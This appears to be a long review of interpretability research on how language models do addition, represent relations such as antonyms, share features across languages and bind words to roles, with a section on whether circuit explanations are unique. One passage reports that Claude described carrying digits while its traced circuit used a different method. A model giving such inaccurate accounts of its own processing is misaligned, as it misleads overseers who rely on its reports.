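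"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies store a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle that repeats after *T* numbers, and the *a* term stretches the circles into a generalized helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even.

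Neighboring numbers are 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, but 85 and 95 fall at the same point there. Together, the two circles can identify 95 reliably.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced the state of the first number in a sum with that of a different number, then restored all or part of the original state. The table shows how much each restoration raised the logit of the original answer at the layer where it worked best.

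| What the researchers put back | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The complete original state | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions that vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no such effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the fit's success. But the helix does not capture everything about numbers, since it did worse than the nine directions along which the activations vary most on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

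In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14–18 then build a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19–27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock method, rotating one number by the other.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give less evidence for the rotation than for the helix. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and only hypothesize that it uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. They acknowledge that models may use other methods alongside the clock.

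### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that these models combine many simple rules, each of which narrows down the answer, rather than memorizing whole sums or following a general algorithm.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" uses 226 − 68 = 158 as its running example. One neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but 158 gets support from more of them than a wrong number does.

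The researchers used activation patching to find a circuit for arithmetic, which retained 96% of the model's performance on average across the four operations. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the second half of the network were enough. They then compared the inputs that activate each of these neurons with rules they had defined, such as "the result is in this range" or "the first number is even", and assigned a neuron to a rule if the overlap was above 60%. They matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule, and a neuron could fit more than one.

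Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and usually by less on other problems. For each problem in a second test, the researchers removed neurons belonging to the rules that should matter for it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. So the labels predict which problems a neuron helps to solve, even though the researchers chose the labels and a neuron can match one imperfectly.

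The theory also has to explain the model's mistakes. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This could happen if a rule were imprecise and failed to respond to some of the problems it should cover. Noise in a more unified procedure could have the same effect, so the errors do not show which of the two views is correct.

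### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's researchers traced a single sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe an attribution graph with two parallel paths:

- The approximate path has features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

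95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the last digit determines the answer as long as the approximate path is off by less than five.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before, in which a rough estimate takes the place of carrying. Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe it, while training shaped the calculation only by rewarding correct predictions. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about its circuit.

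The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9 = 18. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so it should end at minute 45.

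The swap is good evidence that Claude reuses a piece of its addition circuit, at least in this citation. It is still unknown how the model recognizes that it needs to add and which numbers to use. The examples were also chosen from the successes. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture a small part of what the model does.

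### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. It does not move halfway round a circle of months, like the hand of a clock. The clock method is a natural one to look for here, because months, weekdays and hours repeat and language models arrange them in circles.

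Llama was much less accurate when the sum went past the end of the cycle, such as from December to January. This suggests that it may not add by moving around a circle, because on a circle that step is like any other.

| Task | Accuracy when the sum stays within the cycle | Accuracy when it goes past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

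To locate the calculation, the researchers searched for small subspaces of the residual stream whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable results. For example, they took the starting month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". If the subspace holds the starting month, the answer should change to December. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time in all three tasks. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work instead. Ordinary addition showed a similar change at the same layer, which suggests that this block combines the two numbers in every task.

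The most informative tests moved states between tasks. When the researchers put the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, whatever the original question was. At layer 18, this kind of transfer succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it was about as accurate as the model normally is. In the other direction, the state from "six months after August" made Llama complete a written sum with 14 or sometimes 114. Counting answers like 114 as correct, the transfer gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so the state must have held more than the name of the month.

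For "twenty months after October", the sum should be 30 (10 + 20). When the state from a months question that Llama had answered wrongly was transferred into a written sum, Llama produced the correct number in 63% of interventions. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month. This is close to a readout failure, and the evidence is better than in most of the counting studies because the model itself output the right number, without a probe to read the state.

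Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circles by training probes on written sums. They found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not the 12 or 7 that one would expect for months or weekdays. When they used these probes to change the sum inside a question about months, weekdays or hours, the answer changed as predicted. For instance, to change the answer to "four months after March" from July to June, they turned each circle from the angle for 7 to the angle for 6. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so other parts of the state probably also affect the answer.

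Much of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in its MLP block. Switching them off lowered accuracy on written sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block instead lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching those two off moved some of the probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

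The study covers one model and only questions about counting forward in time, so it doesn't show how Llama would find the month four months before July. It also doesn't explain how the model gets from 14 to February. The model probably doesn't use a general ability to calculate remainders, because Llama did worse when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 than on the equivalent questions about days, months and hours.

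### How far the accounts conflict

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the helix and the bag of heuristics cannot simply belong to different models. Much of the contrast arises because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the model's whole state, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons one at a time.

A neuron in layer 18 of Llama shows how both descriptions can be right. It responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00, where the last digits are the same. Taken alone, it implements a rule about last digits, which Nikankin and colleagues would call a heuristic. But it belongs to the group of neurons with period 10, whose outputs add up to a point on a circle. The angle of that point gives the last digit of the sum, so the model builds the rotation from such rules.

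Claude's two paths fit the same pattern. The last-digit path has the same function as the circle with period 10, and the approximate path has the same function as the longest circle and the straight line. This similarity in the arithmetic does not establish that Claude stores numbers on a helix.

The accounts conflict over how ordered the rules are. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and regard the circles as only part of it. The evidence from Llama suggests more order, with groups of neurons that each handle one period, but it is weakest for large numbers. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons, most of the resulting errors were in sums of two large numbers, so they think they missed some neurons with long periods. Rules such as "the result is between 150 and 180" may do part of the job they attribute to those neurons.

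The accounts also differ on whether the model multiplies coordinates, as the clock method requires. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive one number through one set of weights and the other through a second set, then multiply the results. That would allow Llama to use the trigonometric identities. In written sums, however, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both sets of weights, so the exact calculation there remains unclear.

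None of these studies shows a procedure that works for numbers of any length, as column addition does. The helix study used numbers below 100, and Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that fit in a single token. A model can handle such cases with a fixed set of circles or rules, without carrying from one column to the next. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split every number into single digits, so they must also combine the digits somehow. Nikankin and colleagues say that a similar analysis of such models might lead to different conclusions.

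Llama uses the same neurons to add in written sums and in problems about months, weekdays and hours. GPT-2 also reuses its comparison circuit for years and prices, but it wrongly applies the circuit to sentences that call for a smaller number. Reuse across topics shows that a circuit isn't tied to one kind of text, but not that the model applies it only where the operation is correct, or that the circuit would still work on much larger numbers.

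## Do models have internal parts for concepts more abstract than number?

The relation "opposite of" holds between *hot* and *cold* and between *buy* and *sell*, pairs that otherwise have little in common. A question about opposites can be worded in different ways, asked in English or French, or posed as multiple choice. A model's representation of the relation is invariant if it stays the same across these changes. A model could answer correctly without an invariant representation, by using one representation of "opposite" for open questions and another for multiple-choice questions. It could also have an invariant representation that contributes little to its answers.

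### Adding a relation to a prompt

Language models can pick up a relation from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model is likely to answer "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the relation from the examples to the answer, mainly in the open model GPT-J. They used activation patching, but first averaged each head's output at the last token over many intact prompts. They then put this average into corrupted prompts such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", whose examples no longer share a relation. A head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over many prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, the heads with the highest scores attended mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold"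 and "small". Adding up these heads' average outputs for one relation gives its function vector:

function vector = Σ average output of each selected head.

If researchers add the antonym vector to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples, such as "fast:", the model tends to answer "slow". The vector is built from averages over many word pairs, so it must carry something about the relation and not just one memorized answer. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but not of invariance, because Todd and colleagues chose the heads using only open-ended English prompts.

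Researchers can also find such heads without patching. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task deviates from an expected average, which requires no corrupted prompts.

### Causal heads and invariant heads

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether the attention heads that cause the right answer also represent the relation the same way across prompt formats. It used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each came in three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice), with 50 prompts per combination, or 1,050 in all. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B.

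The researchers found the function-vector heads by patching, this time averaging the effects over all three formats. To find invariant heads, they recorded each head's output at the last token of every prompt and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs. They then measured how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for every pair of prompts that share a relation and a 0 for every other pair:

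concept score = rank correlation (similarity of outputs, same relation or not).

A head scores highly if it gives similar outputs for a French antonym prompt and an English multiple-choice antonym prompt, but different outputs for antonyms and synonyms. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector. The score measures how a head's outputs are organized, but not whether they affect the answer.

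The table shows how many heads the two rankings had in common.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The top heads of each kind are almost entirely different, although both kinds occur in similar layers. The separation is less complete further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 100 heads of each kind have six in common. Two random sets of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would share about two, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance.

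The vectors also differ in how much they depend on the question format. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for one relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within a question type, even function vectors for different relations were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.90. A multiple-choice antonym prompt thus produced a vector more like that of a multiple-choice translation prompt than that of an open-ended antonym prompt. The multiple-choice vectors still clustered together when the model had to answer with a word, so the need to answer with a letter does not explain the clustering. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a question type.

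Because patching within one format might favor heads specific to that format, Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from each format into corrupted prompts of another in Llama 3.1 70B. In all six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one of the top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. The two tests that patched into multiple-choice prompts are weak, because the patching raised the probability of the right answer by at most 0.02, compared with 0.12 to 0.41 in the other four.

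These results show that function-vector heads can cause the right answer across some changes of format, even though their outputs vary with the format. They do not establish whether concept-vector heads have a causal role as a group. If many heads carry the same information, replacing any one of them may change little.

### Steering in familiar and new formats

To compare the effects of function vectors and concept vectors, the researchers wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt has three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, and two English-to-French translations. Without intervention, the models tend to translate the next word. The researchers tried to make them apply the other relation instead by adding one of the vectors to the state at the last token. The mixed prompts were open-ended and mostly in English, like some of the prompts the vectors were taken from. Other vectors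 came from prompts in a different format, either French or multiple-choice.

In one example, the query was "salty". Llama 3.1 70B initially gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and only 2% to the antonym "sweet". Adding an antonym vector had the following effects.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector: largest gain | Concept vector: largest gain |
|---|---|---|
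| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" is the beginning of *sucré*, French for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts carried both the relation and a push toward French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly reproduced the multiple-choice format. Function vectors from Spanish prompts had almost the same effect as those from French prompts, so the effect was not specific to French prompts.

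More generally, function vectors usually had larger effects in the familiar format, but they often became weaker or failed in a new one, especially when they came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects, which varied less with the format of the prompts they came from. In all four models, changing that format also changed the distribution of predicted next words less for concept vectors than for function vectors.

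Another test mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"), rather than an English word. The vectors therefore seem to represent the concept of an antonym without specifying English, while the prompt determines the language.

Steering with concept vectors shows that they can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15, depending on the model, after choosing the strength that worked best on antonym prompts. Concept vectors also had almost no effect on prompts without examples, where function vectors can introduce a relation the prompt doesn't contain. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation already present in the prompt. The researchers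 suggest that concept-vector heads may detect a relation that function-vector heads then carry out, or that they may be a backup circuit that works independently. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of the two Llama models by the same researchers, found that a concept vector could match the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. This resembles the readout failures in counting, although a model can represent that a task calls for an antonym without representing which word is the antonym.

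The earlier study also tested "previous" and "next" and found no invariant representation of them. It used lists such as the days of the week, and rows of symbols where the model had to name the nearest word or letter before or after a star. The vectors grouped by familiar lists, or by whether the items were words or letters. The models may lack a general concept of "next". However, these tasks also differ more than the antonym tasks do, since one requires recalling a known order and the other requires finding a position in the prompt. Cosine similarity would also miss a shared representation that takes a different direction in each task.

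### A comparison with human brain activity

The September 2026 study *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* by Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues adds another way to choose attention heads, by their similarity to human brain activity. In an experiment that recruited 25 adults, participants saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B. Researchers recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity of their brains (EEG). The study also tested 17 language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using words or symbols instead of icons.

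The eight patterns make 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the average signal from the front of the scalp differed between the two patterns. A head received a high brain score if its outputs differed most for the same pairs. The researchers also ranked the heads by causal effect, as is done to find function vectors, and by invariance across words, symbols and question types, as is done to find concept vectors.

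They then switched off more and more heads in the order of each ranking and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after switching off the same number of random heads. The table shows where the average difference was largest.

| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads switched off at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect (function vectors) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
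| Invariance (concept vectors) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing concept-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. This is the best evidence so far that models use these heads, which patching one head at a time had not detected. But removing 19.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 70B means removing about 1,000, while the concept vectors in the steering experiments used at most five. With so many heads removed, the sets chosen by different rankings could share many heads, so the damage may not come from the most invariant ones.

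The brain scores were almost unrelated to causal effect (an average rank correlation of 0.02). Their correlation with the concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in the Llama models and negative in the chat-trained Qwen models. A head that resembles human brain activity is therefore not reliably abstract or important to the answer. These correlations are based on only eight patterns and one averaged brain signal, and that signal may reflect visual inspection and attention as well as reasoning.

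Some heads with high brain scores attended to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Across the models, this attention also resembled where people looked, yet switching off such heads did less damage on average than switching off random ones. In five of the eight patterns the unique symbol is also the answer, so people may have looked at it because it was unique or because it was the answer. Other heads attended to repeated symbols. Removing 130 of these from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the concept-vector heads with 100% accuracy.

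### "Opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues studied features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are finer units than whole heads. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced an attribution graph for each prompt. All three graphs had features for smallness, antonyms and largeness, as well as features for the language of the prompt. Of 27 features in the parts the researchers labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

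The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt.
- They replaced the smallness features with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features for the prompt's language with those for another, and the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

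These swaps are evidence that the model uses the features causally and that they are invariant across languages, because features from an English prompt had the same effect in French and Chinese. By contrast, Opiełka's function vectors from French prompts pushed the model toward French. The results may be compatible, because a function vector sums the complete outputs of several heads, which can contain both a relation and a language, while the features in Claude separate the two. Lindsey and colleagues also kept the question format the same, so they did not test a change of format, which affected function vectors most.

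The evidence comes from a few words, and the synonym swap required raising the features to six times their normal activity. The antonym features also seem to produce "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs can't show.

To see how common shared features are, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and computed

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either.

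Translations shared many more features in the middle layers than unrelated paragraphs did, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. This is correlational evidence of invariance across languages, since a shared feature need not affect the output. Anthropic says that sharing increases with model scale, but it compared only one smaller model. The sharing is also uneven. Features for saying "large" had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which the researchers take as a sign that English is the model's default output language.

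### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some abstract steps never appear in the prompt or the answer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can identify Texas and then recall its capital, or use a memorized direct link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph for Claude contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favor "Austin".

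Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This shows that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in answering the Dallas prompt. When the replacement was not a US state, the researchers sometimes had to make it stronger to change the answer, so the step from place to capital may not work the same way for all places.

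Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same two steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. They estimated each neuron's contribution with a method similar to attribution patching, but first replaced the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations specific to the prompt. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five leading answers. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand, based on automatically generated descriptions, and sorted them into six groups much like those in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

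Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. For example, when the Texas group was suppressed, the top answer became the capital of another state. The similarity to Claude is less independent than it may seem, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and chose neurons whose descriptions fit.

A test on 50 such questions avoids some of this problem. The researchers varied the activity of one "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal level. In most of the questions, this could change the model's leading answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model evidently had the intermediate result available, and this neuron helped it move from the state to its capital. The results show causal use across many cities, but all 50 questions had the same form, so they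 provide little evidence about invariance to wording or language.

### Agreement between subject and verb

Researchers can use grammar to compare many languages at once. Spanish verbs change with the subject (*hablo*, *hablas*, *habla*), Swedish uses *talar* for every subject, and English adds an ending only in forms such as "she speaks". *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examined subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and six models from five families. Twenty-four of the languages mark agreement in the forms tested, four do not, and English does so only in the third person singular.

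The prompts gave a verb and a pronoun and asked for the present-tense form. Each pair of prompts differed in the pronoun, such as "I" and "she". The researchers patched one attention head at a time and measured how much this restored the model's preference for the right ending. They repeated this for every head to map the important heads for each language, then correlated the maps for different languages within the same model.

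Languages that mark agreement had clearly similar maps, including some that are not closely related. The maps were less similar when the researchers measured any rise in the score of the right form instead of the contrast between two endings. On this broader measure, which also works for languages without agreement, such as Swedish, the languages that mark agreement resembled one another much more than they resembled the others. English resembled them more in the third person singular, where it needs an ending. This suggests that the shared heads respond to the need for agreement and not just to the language of the prompt.

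Patching shows that the heads affect the verb form in each language. The correlations show that important heads tend to be in the same places, but not that they do the same thing. The researchers compared the size of each effect and ignored its direction, so a head that favors the right ending in Spanish and opposes it in another language would count as similar in both.

The study also measured where the important heads attend, dividing each head's attention among the pronoun, the verb's basic form and everything else. For heads that two languages shared, these profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93. High values are easy to reach with only three categories, one of which receives most of the attention. Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which the study treats as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Moving a head's output from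 a Spanish prompt into an Italian one would be a better test of invariance.

### Words and the roles they fill

"Subject" is a more abstract concept than any particular noun, because almost any noun can be a subject. A model has to keep track of which word fills which role. If it represented a sentence by adding up vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

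McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models solve this problem by multiplying a vector for each word by a vector for its role. Suppose *cats* is (1, 2), *dogs* is (3, 1), *subject* is (1, 0) and *object* is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a small table, and adding the tables for the two nouns gives

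cats chase dogs: (1, 3 / 2, 1)

dogs chase cats: (3, 1 / 1, 2),

where the slash separates the two rows. The sentences now have different representations, and each still consists of reusable parts. In general, the proposed form is

state = W(Σ word ⊗ role) + *b*,

where ⊗ is this multiplication and W and *b* convert the result into the model's own format.

Their method, DISCOVER, fits this equation to a network's internal states. The researchers specify the roles in advance, and the method learns the vectors. The best test is to replace the real states with the equation's output and see whether the network still works.

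They first examined the state at the final period of a list or sentence in seven language models. A separate network trained to reconstruct the text from that state could usually also reconstruct it from the equation's output. This shows that word order can be decoded in this form, but not that the language models use it.

Researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on six tasks: arithmetic, logical deduction, running short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the model's states for the variable parts of the input at every layer. With the best set of roles, accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task.

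They also edited single parts of the states. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for *polite* describing the object and added the one for *polite* describing the subject. The model then usually rewrote the sentence as if it had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. This is strong evidence that the model uses these vectors to produce its answers on these tasks.

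The equation could still have learned a separate code for each pairing, such as *cats* as a subject. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out when fitting the equation, then tried it on inputs that contained them. Without a systematic way to combine words and roles, it could do no better than guess the order of three unfamiliar pairings, which would be right one time in 3! = 6. DISCOVER clearly beat this kind of baseline on inputs with several unfamiliar pairings in every gpt-oss-20b task except arithmetic. This result is about how the model represents pairings. The model may have seen all of them in training, so the result doesn't show whether it can handle new ones.

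This is evidence that a role keeps the same form whichever word fills it. It doesn't show whether the role also keeps that form across tasks, because the researchers fitted a separate equation for each task and layer. The vector for "subject" may differ between forming a question and changing the tense. Researchers could test this by transferring role vectors between tasks, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums and months in Llama. To identify the circuit, they would also need to find the components that combine words with roles, since DISCOVER describes only the resulting states.

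## Could a different circuit explain the same behaviour?

Most of the studies described so far propose one mechanism and test whether it fits the model, but another mechanism could fit just as well. A statistical model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether circuits are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation passes the usual tests.

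### Two readings of one network

A small example shows how an explanation can be ambiguous even when every weight is known. The following network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *a* and *b* is 1:

h₁ = *a* + *b*

h₂ = *a* + *b* − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
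| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe this network in logic gates, a researcher has to decide which values of each neuron count as "on". Suppose h₁ counts as on at 1 or above, and h₂ only at 1.5. Then h₁ computes "*a* or *b*", h₂ computes "*a* and *b*", and the output is "h₁ but not h₂". But h₁ could count as on only at 2, and h₂ at 0.5 or above. The neurons then swap roles, and the output is "h₂ but not h₁". Both readings give the right answer for every input.

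We can distinguish the two readings by running the network on 0 and 1 but setting h₂ to 1.5, its value on 1 and 1. If h₂ means "and", this switches it on, so the answer should change to 0. If h₂ means "or", it was already on, so the answer should stay at 1. The output is 3 − 6 = −3. If any output below 0.5 counts as 0, the answer has changed, so h₂ means "and".

More than one explanation can fit the results of interventions. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, tested every possible circuit in it, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The researchers also chose two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the steps of each one under interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were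 159 ways to place them in the network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to map an algorithm onto the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation.

These figures don't carry over directly to language models. The 85 circuits only had to be faithful, and some might have failed the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small, because they left out a second route. Networks that learned several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns many tasks. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

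Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations for the same behaviour may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Rival explanations of counting, such as that a model counts fruits or that it counts commas, often make different predictions. Researchers can then settle the question by testing new inputs, provided they have thought of the rival explanation.

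### Patches that create a path

Interventions can also mislead by making a network do something that it doesn't normally do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x*. It has three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ also stores the input but has no connection to the output, while h₂ has a connection but is always 0.

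When the network runs on 3, its state is (3, 0, 3). Patching in h₃ from a run on 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. A researcher could instead patch along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 2 in h₁, and the patch spreads that difference over both units, adding 1 to each. The state becomes (4, 1, 3), and the output is again 5, because 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This second patch works by switching on a dormant path through h₂, although it can look as if it found where the network stores its input.

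Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small's completion of sentences about John and Mary. The model relies on a signal for which name came first. They searched for this signal in the residual stream and in an MLP block that contributes little to the task, according to the original circuit study. They used distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it gives the desired answers. In the table, 0% means the patch did not change the model's preference between the names, and more than 100% means it reversed the preference on average.

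| What the researchers patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The complete state | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP block had a substantial effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that should not matter. Many such parts are possible in an MLP block. The block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so the neurons can vary in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the block's output. The researchers could even find a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

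In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the same test would reject correct explanations. In the copying network, raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Part of the h₃ direction therefore counts as irrelevant, and removing that part destroys 80% of the patch's effect, even though h₃ is plainly the unit that matters. They also regard the MLP direction as a failure to find anything, because it changed GPT-2's answer in only about 4% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

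The objection weakens the evidence in the middle row of the table, but not the evidence in the bottom row. If the MLP block carried the signal, transplanting its complete state should have moved the answer in the expected direction, but it did not. Both studies also found that patching one direction in the residual stream changed the answer, in 75% of cases in the first study and about 70% in the second.

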